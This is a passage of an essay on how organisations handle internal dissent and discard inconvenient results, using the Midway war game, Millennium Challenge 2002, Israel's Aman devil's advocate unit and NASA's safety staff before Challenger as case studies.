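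The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey counted nine hits in the decisive attack (three on Soryu, two on Akagi and four on Kaga), the same number the dice gave in the war game. This may be a coincidence, or hindsight may have altered somebody's memory. Either way, the match doesn't show that the dice were accurate, because American carrier aircraft scored the real hits. Land-based aircraft attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly that morning and never hit one.

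### Resetting a game and discarding its result

Ugaki may therefore have had sound reasons for his ruling. Nine hits were too many for land-based bombers, and even three proved to be too high an estimate. He also had the fleet's senior officers together for only a few days and needed to rehearse further operations, in which they could not practise using a carrier already sunk in the game.

A game can be reset without discarding its result. Suppose the restaurant owner from the first section is playing through her first six months on the kitchen table, and her cousin's pizzeria bankrupts her in week two by halving its prices. She can reasonably put the money back and carry on, since she also needs to practise for month three. She discards the result only if she then tells her bank that the restaurant survived, or never works out what to do about a price cut. A good reset leaves a record of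 the first result, an explanation of it, and either a change of plan or a reason for keeping the plan. Outsiders can look for these years later, even though they usually can't prove what an umpire's motives were.

The Japanese navy did somewhat better by this test than its reputation suggests. On 4 June Nagumo held back about half his aircraft, armed to attack ships, so someone had evidently considered that American carriers might appear. He then ordered crews to rearm those aircraft for a second strike on Midway, about an hour before a scout plane reported a carrier.

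The navy did less about the plan's assumption that the Americans would not know of the attack in advance. American carriers could be waiting near Midway only if they had sailed before the attack, and anyone who trusted Japan's codes would have found that far-fetched. But American codebreakers had uncovered the plan, a possibility that Yamamoto refused to consider, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. A game in which the American player could act on a leaked plan would have shown the damage a leak might do, even if nobody present believed the plan had leaked.

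The Japanese navy had rehearsed the attack on Pearl Harbor in September 1941, before its first victories of the war. In the first run, the defenders found the approaching carriers and inflicted heavy losses. The planners changed the approach, tried again and did much better. A bad result therefore led them to revise the plan before the victories but apparently changed very little afterwards, as success-induced rigidity predicts. But this is only one pair of games, and the Pearl Harbor planners had more than two months to make changes, while Nagumo's carriers were due to sail for Midway within four weeks.

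There is also evidence that commitment to the plan mattered more than earlier victories. Yamamoto had also threatened to resign in 1941 to override critics of the Pearl Harbor attack, before any success could have made him complacent. Success must have made the threat harder to resist the second time. The pressure to keep an approved plan on schedule is enough to explain why Ugaki changed the score, but it doesn't explain as well why Nagumo's staff had no answer to the question about an ambush. They had spent five months raiding at will, so victory disease seems a better explanation for their failure.

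### Van Riper sinks the fleet

Millennium Challenge 2002 was the largest joint military experiment the United States had ever run. Congress required it, and 13,500 service members took part, according to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. It cost about $250 million. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly by combining military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure on carefully chosen points. The concept relied on "operational net assessment", a system for pooling intelligence about an enemy and predicting its reactions.

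Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played a rogue commander in a scenario set in 2007. The United States supported the commander's government, which was weak and had lost control of him. The country was modelled on Iran, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002). Van Riper knew the Americans could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and saw no American reaction. When the Americans issued what looked to him like an ultimatum, he struck first, from air, sea and land. The attack defeated the American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare*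 (2024). Most published accounts put the losses at 16 or 19 ships.

Van Riper protested in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated three days before the exercise ended. He described a long series of interventions by the control group, the staff who ran the game. These were some of them:

| When | What the control group did | Why |
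|---|---|---|
| From the start | Barred major red attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to run the American side all night |
| After the attack | Counted only four American ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship | The Americans needed enough ships to continue |
| From 29 July | Sent orders to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing him | The simulation had to match landings by real troops |
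| 29 July to 3 August | Refused requests to use chemical weapons, then took control of them | Use didn't fit the commander's scripted personality, and a reply would be too secret for the exercise |
| 5 August | Scripted a surrender on two of four islands | The Americans couldn't muster enough force to attack all four |
| 5 to 9 August | Scripted the red commander's location until his planned death | The Americans couldn't find him |

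The control group ordered the red side's air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb the expected American strikes, and planned to switch off any that survived. The American side also fired 67 more missile interceptors of one type than would have existed by 2007, even on an accelerated schedule. The ban on chemical weapons took away one of Van Riper's most dangerous options. Lehman Brothers' stress tests later had the same weakness, because the bank left out some of its largest exposures.

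Van Riper rated the effect of each restriction separately and conceded that several hardly mattered, which makes his complaint more credible. But he considered the effect of the scripting very significant. He thought the exercise might have helped train people but could not show that the new concepts worked.

### The command's defence

General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, and Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiment, answered these criticisms at a press briefing a month after Millennium Challenge. The Department of Defense published the briefing as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The command had real troops waiting in the field and could borrow its C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a real war, commanders would wait for a chemical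 cloud to clear or land somewhere else, but the experiment had no time to wait and no other training areas to land in.

The case for refloating the ships is strong. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that a player who dies on the first day can either sit idle for 13 days or come back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes him and accepts the argument.

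Kernan also gave reasons to doubt the size of Van Riper's victory. Real ships taking part in the landings had to stay in peacetime training lanes near the coast. The software moved their simulated counterparts to the same positions, within easy reach of an enemy, whereas the navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. Operators had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because these kept firing at commercial traffic. Van Riper's report deals with only part of this. An expert recalculated the losses after discovering that American missiles in the simulation couldn't shoot down air-launched ones, but this reduced the losses by only one cruiser and left the fleet's position near the shore unchanged.

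These flaws were a good reason to run the attack again with the ships in realistic positions and their defences working. Neither Kernan nor Van Riper describes a rerun. About seven weeks after the attack, when asked whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, Kernan said he had not yet had a chance to assess what happened.

### What the command learned anyway

The command accepted part of the result. Kernan and Cash publicly admitted that the fleet had been lost, and Cash said the operational net assessment had "obviously" failed, because the American staff had no idea that an attack was coming. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, was less surprised. Kernan sent only two of his four main concepts forward for approval. He held back operational net assessment and effects-based operations, the idea of planning every action by its effect on the enemy's whole system, even though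 both were central to rapid decisive operations.

A second task force of the Defense Science Board, reporting in September 2003, reviewed the experiment's findings but not its design. Its members could not tell from the command's presentations how far the experiment had included threats meant to keep American forces out of a region, such as Van Riper's attack. They also complained that the briefers mixed what had happened with opinions about it, and asked for a simple "good/bad/ugly" account of the fight. The command eventually conceded in its final report that scripting had guaranteed an American victory, as Micah Zenko found when he reconstructed the exercise for War on the Rocks in 2015.

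Van Riper's report stayed secret much longer. Nate Jones, a journalist and open-records campaigner, recounts in The Spokesman-Review that he requested it in 2013 and waited eleven years for a partly censored copy. Gary Anderson, who was on the red team, and Dave Dilegge judge in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that the command's credibility never recovered. They say teachers have long used the game as an example of how not to run one.

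It is harder to show that discarding the result did damage. The National Security Archive presents the game as a forecast of the trouble American forces later had in Iraq, but that trouble came mainly from insurgents and roadside bombs on land, while Van Riper's most striking success was against ships. He has a better claim to have been right about the concepts. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of Joint Forces Command, ordered it to stop using both effects-based operations and operational net assessment.

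### A plan that had to pass

American forces had beaten Iraq in 1991 and driven the Taliban from power in a few weeks in late 2001, and those victories could explain why the command dismissed Van Riper. He made a related point in an interview reprinted in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), where he warned Americans not to assume that overwhelming force would always let them dominate.

But the command had behaved the same way before the war in Afghanistan. Zenko describes an earlier game, Unified Vision 2001, in which the control group let the American side destroy enemy missiles even though its commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the game had supported its concepts. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next game would be "a free play and honest exercise". Internal challenge therefore did not obviously decline after the victory in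 Afghanistan. Kernan even brought Van Riper into Millennium Challenge because he was controversial, which a complacent commander would be unlikely to do.

The pressure to validate a plan is a much better explanation than complacency, because Joint Forces Command had few successes of its own. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in 2002 that the Pentagon had not approved or carried out any recommendation from the command's joint experiments. The command now had a mandate from Congress, thousands of troops in the field and a concept it had spent more than two years developing. Van Riper's report quotes the official analysis plan, which defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of that concept and did not include rejecting it.

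## Israeli military intelligence and its devil's advocate unit, 1967 to 2023

Israel's military intelligence directorate, known as Aman, has a permanent unit whose task is to contradict Aman's own assessments. Most war games, by contrast, end within weeks, and the players return to other jobs. Aman created the unit after Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise in October 1973. It still existed when Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, took Israel by surprise in October 2023.

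Aman is part of the army, but it also advises the prime minister and cabinet on whether war is coming, so a mistake by its research staff can mislead the whole government.

### What the victory of 1967 seemed to prove

In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, and Israel took the Sinai peninsula in less than a week. The natural lesson was that Egypt could not fight Israel again until it could counter Israel's air force. The forecast of Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, followed the same reasoning and came to be known in Israel as "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the 1973 war, summarised the conception as holding that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only alongside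 Egypt.

The conception assumed that Egypt would go to war only if it could win. According to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), President Anwar Sadat had a more modest aim, which was to trap Israel in a war it could not sustain and force it to negotiate Sinai's return. Aman had evidence of this change. In October 1972, Sadat told his generals that Egypt would fight with what it had, as Yosef Kuperwasser, who headed Aman's research division until 2006, notes in a Hebrew essay on the "perfect storm" behind the 2023 failure (2025). The commission's criticism that the conception was "obsolete" is fair.

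Testimony to the commission suggests that victory had made Israel's commanders overconfident. Ariel Sharon, who led a reserve armoured division in the war, said the army was too "used to winning", according to Israel National News. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, said the defence establishment had been fairly certain it could hold off a first strike. Both men spoke after a near-disaster, when overconfidence was an obvious thing to blame.

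The commission's findings on planning are harder to dismiss as hindsight. Aman's director had promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way. The army trusted him so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone if the warning failed.

### Reports that stopped on the way up

Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov tracked enemy units' positions for the intelligence branch of Southern Command, which faced Egypt. On 1 and 3 October 1973 he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, two papers on the Egyptian build-up, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. He argued that it pointed to war and that Egypt's announced military exercise might be a cover. Gedalia did not pass the papers on. Another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack, as Keinon reported in *Protocols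 show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, an article on the commission's declassified records.

Aman's leaders might not have changed their minds if they had seen Siman-Tov's papers. Their researchers already had many warnings and explained them away, treating Syria's deployment as defensive and Egypt's as an exercise. The director, Major General Eli Zeira, also held back from using extra means of gathering information. On 5 October Aman still rated the probability of war as "low", and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning Zeira finally warned that the attack would come at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m.

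The commission described Zeira as brilliant, extremely self-confident and ready to act as the final judge of intelligence questions. But he had held the job for only a year and had inherited the conception. Brigadier General Arye Shalev had run research since the autumn of 1967, a few months after the victory. Shalev testified that he reconsidered the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his assessments never departed from it. It recommended removing both men from their posts, along with the army's chief of staff, David Elazar.

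The commission found that Dayan had acted reasonably on the advice he received. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, points out that the commission's focus on career officers left politicians largely out of the story. Bruce Riedel, a former American intelligence analyst quoted by Hanauer and Connell, argues that political leaders believed in the conception just as deeply. If so, an intelligence officer brave enough to challenge it would have met scepticism outside Aman too.

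The events of 1973 only partly fit the idea of success-induced rigidity. Bad decisions followed a great victory, but it is hard to show that internal challenge declined in between. The victory may have made Aman's researchers more certain, but Israel had no system of rival assessments to lose. According to the commission, Aman had for many years been the only body assessing intelligence for the government.

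### A unit told to argue the opposite

The commission wanted more than one organisation to assess intelligence. Israel gave research roles to the army's regional commands, the foreign ministry, the Mossad, which works abroad, and the Shin Bet, which handles domestic security. Aman also set up a review department, widely known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

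*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) has the best English description of the devil's advocate unit's powers. The unit regularly criticised the research division's work and wrote papers arguing against its assessments. It also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely, so that somebody would examine them. Its papers went directly to Aman's director and all the major decision-makers, so the research division could not suppress them. Kuperwasser says the staff were experienced, creative officers whom the analysts respected.

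The unit was small, however, and Kuperwasser did not describe it as having the power to block an assessment or put troops on alert. One of its former heads, Shlomo Kashi, was a colonel, while a brigadier general ran the research division. In a 2023 book on the unit's first five decades, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza found that it was more effective when Aman's director trusted its head, according to a review in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*.

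Aman had another safeguard for people like Lieutenant Siman-Tov. Any analyst who disagreed with the official assessment could write a "different opinion" memo. Kuperwasser reported in 2007 that senior officers did not criticise analysts for writing these memos, but that analysts seldom wrote them. He suggested this might be because the official assessment already included their views. Analysts may also have doubted that a memo was worth the trouble, whatever their superiors said.

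Kuperwasser's favourable account should be read with some caution, because he had just spent five years running the division that the unit was supposed to criticise. He may have praised the unit because he was unusually open to criticism, or because he found the arrangement comfortable.

### Warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence had believed that Hamas was too weak to invade and preferred to govern Gaza and improve its economy. Fighting in May 2021 had strengthened that belief. Kuperwasser's 2025 essay says that Israeli officials thought they had badly damaged Hamas and that a new border barrier had ended the use of its attack tunnels. Hamas considered the fighting an achievement and began building a plan around surprise.

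According to Israel's Channel 12, as relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head wrote two notes, on 21 and 26 September, challenging the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. The notes reportedly went to all the decision-makers in the army and government. He reportedly made the same case at Aman's annual strategic assessment on 26 September and at a weekly debate before its director the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

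Channel 12 took this account from a letter that the officer wrote in December 2023, two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress how clearly he had spoken. An inquiry should be able to check his claims easily using the dates and lists of recipients. Even if they are accurate, Channel 12's report has him predicting a confrontation but not describing an invasion by thousands of fighters.

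Kuperwasser says it is not known whether the unit dissented about Hamas, but that if it did, it influenced nobody. He also cites a published report that about two weeks before the attack, Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas. The devil's advocate unit was the obvious choice for such a review, but Aman gave the task to the head of the Palestinian section in its research division, who was among those responsible for the assessment and saw no reason to change it.

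Several junior staff had more specific evidence. In 2022 Aman had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for a large attack, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall". A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, noticed that Hamas was practising parts of it. The officer, known publicly as V, warned that the plan no longer existed "only on paper". Hanauer and Connell, who relied heavily on press reports, say a lieutenant colonel replied that her scenario sounded imaginary. They also describe border sentries, most of them young women, who reported people studying the fence with maps and digging near it. A superior told the sentries that the people were farmers, and a senior commander threatened one sentry with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

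Accounts differ on how widely V's warnings circulated. The Jerusalem Post describes an email she sent to many recipients after senior intelligence officers had not addressed her earlier ones. Kuperwasser says she wrote to a limited circle, so her message never reached the higher levels. Both could be true if the many recipients worked in the same few intelligence offices. No analyst issued a formal "different opinion" memo before the attack, although Kuperwasser believes one would have reached senior officers and required an answer.

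If these accounts are right, the unit's head argued from Hamas's motives and V argued from Hamas's training. The two arguments were much stronger together than either was alone, but there is no sign that anyone combined them.

### What the inquiries established

The army published its main investigations in February 2025. It blamed a decades-long misunderstanding of Hamas, according to an English summary described in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). It also concluded that it had grossly underestimated the group, Sasipornkarn reported in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (2025). Zitun reported in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that intelligence officers had believed they knew everything, while the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, did not know about Jericho Wall. The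 investigators judged the surprise and collapse worse than in 1973.

Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* says that the investigation also found many reassuring signs that night, and that senior officers received only part of the information. Nobody briefed the commander of the air force. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reported that the Shin Bet, in its own findings published in March 2025, admitted it had obtained Hamas's battle plans but not taken them seriously.

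The army later rejected the first investigation by its Operations Division and had it redone. The new version describes confusion during calls among commanders at about 3 a.m. and 3.30 a.m., according to a Channel 12 report relayed by Israel National News.

These inquiries support the broad claim that Israel had important evidence and misread it. The organisations had little to gain from these official admissions, though the army was investigating itself and did not publish everything. Accounts of the devil's advocate unit's four warnings and the dismissive reply to V come from the press, and later studies that repeat them do not independently confirm them.

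Halevi's ignorance of Jericho Wall also shows that a right of direct access may achieve little. A note saying that Hamas wanted a confrontation would have been easier for him to set aside if he didn't know that Hamas had a detailed plan for one.

### Did the unit decay, or did nobody believe it?

Kuperwasser's 2025 essay argues that the unit lost influence over the years and that people paid less attention to it. The other safeguards from the 1970s weakened too. At least five organisations were responsible for some kind of warning about Gaza, but the extra research bodies used similar information and methods, so all the organisations were wrong together. Courses for intelligence officers dropped the subject of warning of war, which had been their focus about a decade earlier. In 2015 Halevi, then Aman's director, said that the role of intelligence had shifted from classic warning to supporting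 troops during a war.

Success-induced rigidity would look like this over decades. Israel had not faced a surprise attack by a neighbouring army since 1973, and preparing for one came to seem old-fashioned. But the dates are too vague to show that the unit itself steadily declined, and Sternberg and colleagues describe ups and downs. Tamir Hayman, then Aman's director, eventually made the unit a civilian body, which could have weakened its standing among officers or freed its staff from worrying about promotion. Kuperwasser had left Aman 17 years before the 2023 attack, so he did not observe the later years from inside. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), which favours a political explanation of the surprise, argues that the reforms made after 1973 were still present in military routines.

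A rival reading is that the unit worked but could not change what people believed. If Channel 12's account is correct, its head wrote to everyone who mattered and spoke in front of Aman's director ten days before the attack, which would satisfy almost any formal test of a devil's advocate. In Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza's *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), Colonel Kashi had said that opponents attacked the unit's arguments as conjecture and that it was much better at analysis than at persuasion.

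The two readings are compatible, because a unit can still be able to challenge assessments while being used less often. The available evidence fits this better than it fits a unit that had stopped functioning. The decision to give Finkelman's review to somebody else is the best single sign of declining use, though it too comes from a press report.

There are also explanations other than success. Hanauer and Connell blame political leaders for moving attention and intelligence resources from Gaza to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. Uri Bar-Joseph (2025), in *Between Two Failures*, argues that the 1973 surprise came mainly from bad assessment, while the 2023 surprise also involved a severe failure to collect information. Asaf Heller, in *The Road to the Intelligence Failure*, traces the loss of strategic understanding to structural changes that made Aman better at technology and operations.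 Aman's skill at finding targets may have encouraged that shift. If so, success did contribute, but by drawing people and money to other work rather than by making anyone unwilling to listen to critics.

Aman's officers were also willing to give politicians bad news when they believed it themselves. In 2023 Aman sent politicians letters warning that Israel's internal divisions were tempting Iran and Hezbollah to act against the country. Since the October 7 attack, dozens of reservists have alleged that Aman still stifles dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. If they are right, complacency cannot be the only reason dissent is stifled, because Aman can have had very little complacency left after the attack.

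### The trouble with always disagreeing

Kuperwasser argues that the unit lost influence mainly because everyone knew it did not necessarily hold the contrary views it presented. Laboratory experiments on assigned devil's advocates lend support to this explanation. There is also a simple statistical reason to discount a critic who is assigned to disagree.

Suppose war breaks out in 10 of every 1,000 months. A good critic who warns only when the evidence looks worrying might warn in 8 of those 10 months and in 99 of the 990 quiet ones. A warning from this critic would raise the estimated chance of war from 1% to about 7.5%, while a warning from a critic who warns every month would leave it at 1%. Commanders are therefore right to ignore the mere fact that a standing contrarian disagrees. Even the good critic's warnings would be wrong 99 times out of 107, a record that is hard to defend.

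Readers could still judge the unit's argument on its merits, because whether Saudi diplomacy gave Hamas a reason to act did not depend on who raised the subject or why. A contrarian's choice of emphasis is also informative. If the unit rarely pressed one point four times in a week, doing so in September 2023 was a signal. Its head later called the thesis "my central claim", which sounds as if he believed it, but colleagues could not easily tell because his job was to argue against the prevailing view.

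Sternberg and colleagues think the unit's value lies in forcing researchers to compete over interpretations and expose their assumptions. They reject accuracy as the test of its worth, arguing that if the unit were reliably more accurate than the research division, Aman should simply replace the division with it. This is a good defence of the unit's everyday work, but it is less help to a commander who must decide that night whether to wake the troops.

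A commander can take precautions without believing the critic. The Agranat Commission held that Elazar should have recommended a large call-up of reserves by 5 October 1973, even though Egypt's intentions were still unclear. After that war, Aman listed enemy actions that always required a warning, even if there was another explanation for them, and its research division held a daily meeting on warnings. Such a rule ties precautions to what the enemy does rather than what analysts think it means, so nobody has to be persuaded. In 2023 a modest precaution could have mattered a great deal. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said that one hour's notice would have been enough to get his soldiers equipped and in position. As far as Kuperwasser knew, Aman had stopped using both the list and the daily meeting long before the attack.

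## NASA's safety organisation from Apollo to Columbia

Aman's devil's advocates argued about an enemy's intentions, which can't be measured. NASA's safety engineers had an easier task, because most of the hardware came back from each flight and they could inspect it for damage. NASA still lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven, after flying for years with faults that its own staff had recorded. Challenger broke up in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003.

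Internal challenge at NASA came mainly from a permanent safety staff and a series of reviews before each launch. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the shuttle programme, Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the booster rockets, and Kennedy Space Center in Florida prepared and launched the vehicle.

### Safety staff after the Moon landings

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident realised after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff, and it called its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had invited the safety staff to the teleconference on the night before the launch, and they had no representative on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown.

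The commission found that NASA had an extensive safety programme during the Moon landings, with parts that overlapped and checked one another. By 1986 the chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20 at headquarters. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. Johnson had many more safety engineers, but they lacked expertise on Marshall's hardware. The chapter establishes that the safety programme shrank after Apollo, but gives no Apollo-era headcounts to show by how much.

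The safety staff also lacked independence. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Most of Kennedy's safety groups reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for launch. A safety engineer with an objection therefore had to persuade a boss whose own work was in question. The same difficulty arises when an AI lab puts safety staff under its research leaders.

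The commission dated three of the changes, at least roughly:

| Change | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A crew safety panel, which had met 24 times from 1974 to 1978, stopped functioning | 1980 | NASA wanted it only for development and test flights, and its chairman retired in 1981 |
| Marshall no longer had to report most flight-safety problems and trends to Johnson | March 1983 | Johnson's safety director thought the old rules unproductive for the shuttle's "operational phase" |
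| Safety staff shrank at Marshall, and headquarters reorganised and transferred its own | After late 1982 | Managers apparently believed that routine flights needed less checking |

The shuttle first flew in April 1981, and NASA declared it operational in late 1982, after four test flights. Two of the three changes followed that declaration, as expected if success makes organisations rigid. But the crew safety panel, which had brought engineers, project managers and astronauts together, faded away before the shuttle's first flight.

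Because the reporting rules had changed, none of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to the programme's managers at Johnson, whose own safety director had proposed the change. Meanwhile, flights rose from three in 1982 to nine in 1985, so a shrinking safety staff had more to check.

NASA also had outside critics. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress gave legal standing to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which could have up to nine members, no more than four of them from NASA. By 1974 the panel preferred to study management broadly rather than safety alone. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found no sign that the panel had ever examined the part whose failure destroyed the shuttle.

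### How O-ring damage became acceptable

That part was a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which the company Morton Thiokol built as stacks of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty protected them from heat. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. The Presidential Commission traced how Thiokol and NASA responded when it did:

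1. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He wrote two further memos for his branch chief to sign, in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to either.
2. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system.
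3. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle on its own. NASA waived its rule requiring a backup a few months later, days before the next launch.
4. In February 1984, rings came back eroded from the tenth flight. Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA approved the next flight on the strength of that margin.
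5. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, hot gas got past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable".
6. In April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints, farther down the booster, never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches, when engineers had forecast 0.070 at most, and the backup ring eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a formal constraint on launches. He then waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's.

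A preflight safety test probably made the damage worse. Technicians blew air into the joints to check that the rings would seal, and NASA raised the pressure in case the putty was hiding a faulty ring. The air blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas through. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

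The commission's flight-by-flight table lists heat or erosion on a joint's O-ring for two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15. The safety staff were supposed to spot such trends, but nobody did. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the commission that once someone assembled the figures, the trend "just jumps off the page at you". The missed trend is unusually good evidence that weaker challenge made decisions worse, because finding it was routine work and NASA already had the data. A chart might not have been enough, though, since Thiokol and Marshall already knew about the erosion and had reasons for tolerating it.

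### Normalisation of deviance

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains this history as the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find a departure from the design, work out why it is tolerable, and the shuttle flies again. Its safe return seems to confirm their reasoning, so they come to expect that amount of damage, and only something worse will alarm them. A clean flight often followed a damaged one, so the latest fix seemed to have worked.

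Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures, although she had begun her research expecting to find misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. These procedures included a four-level review before each flight, designed to be open and adversarial. But the senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their evidence. Once those engineers had decided that some erosion was safe, reviewers at each level passed that conclusion up to the next.

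Unlike success-induced rigidity, normalisation of deviance can happen even if managers consult their critics as often as ever, because the critics' standards shift too. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the Challenger launch, testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly in normal temperatures. If Vaughan is right, adding more critics from the same team would have achieved little. NASA needed people who would compare the damage with the original design, which allowed none.

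Vaughan also says that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and its history, but some of the testimony contradicts this. Milton Silveira, the chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a dependable backup. Officials have a motive to deny knowledge after a disaster, but the gaps in Marshall's reporting make his denial believable. Some people at headquarters certainly knew by August 1985, when they received a detailed briefing that called the lack of a good backup "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

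### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected the temperature at Kennedy to fall as low as 18°F before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in the first fraction of a second after ignition. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

On the evening of 27 January, the engineers presented their charts by telephone to managers at Marshall and Kennedy. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the discussion from testimony:

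1. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.
2. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying.
3. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they realised they were getting nowhere.
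4. Jerry Mason, Thiokol's senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
5. Thiokol's managers returned to the line and recommended a launch.

Boisjoly and Thompson were authentic dissenters, and nobody seems to have doubted their sincerity. Their company had something close to a veto, since Hardy had promised to respect a refusal. They failed largely because the burden of proof had moved. Contractors normally had to show they were ready to fly, but Boisjoly and Lund both testified that on that evening they felt they had to prove the seals would fail. A critic who warns of a rare accident can hardly ever prove that it will happen. Mason disagreed about the pressure from NASA, and said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him.

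The engineers' evidence was stronger than it seemed. When Boisjoly cited the bad damage on a flight at 53°F, someone on the line answered that hot gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold couldn't be the explanation. This compared two damaged flights and ignored the undamaged ones. The commission later tabulated every flight. The table below covers the joints between segments on the 15 flights from February 1984 until Challenger's, for which those joints were all tested at the same pressure.

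| Temperature of the joints | Flights with signs of heat or erosion | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 67–81°F | 2 | 9 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the six damaged ones would have been about 1%. Challenger's joints were at 31°F at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Someone trained in reliability analysis could have drawn up this table that evening, but NASA's reliability staff were not on the call.

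The programme's senior managers were not on it either. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle manager at Marshall, had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the programme from Johnson, but Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of space flight, knew about Mulloy's launch constraint or the waivers.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

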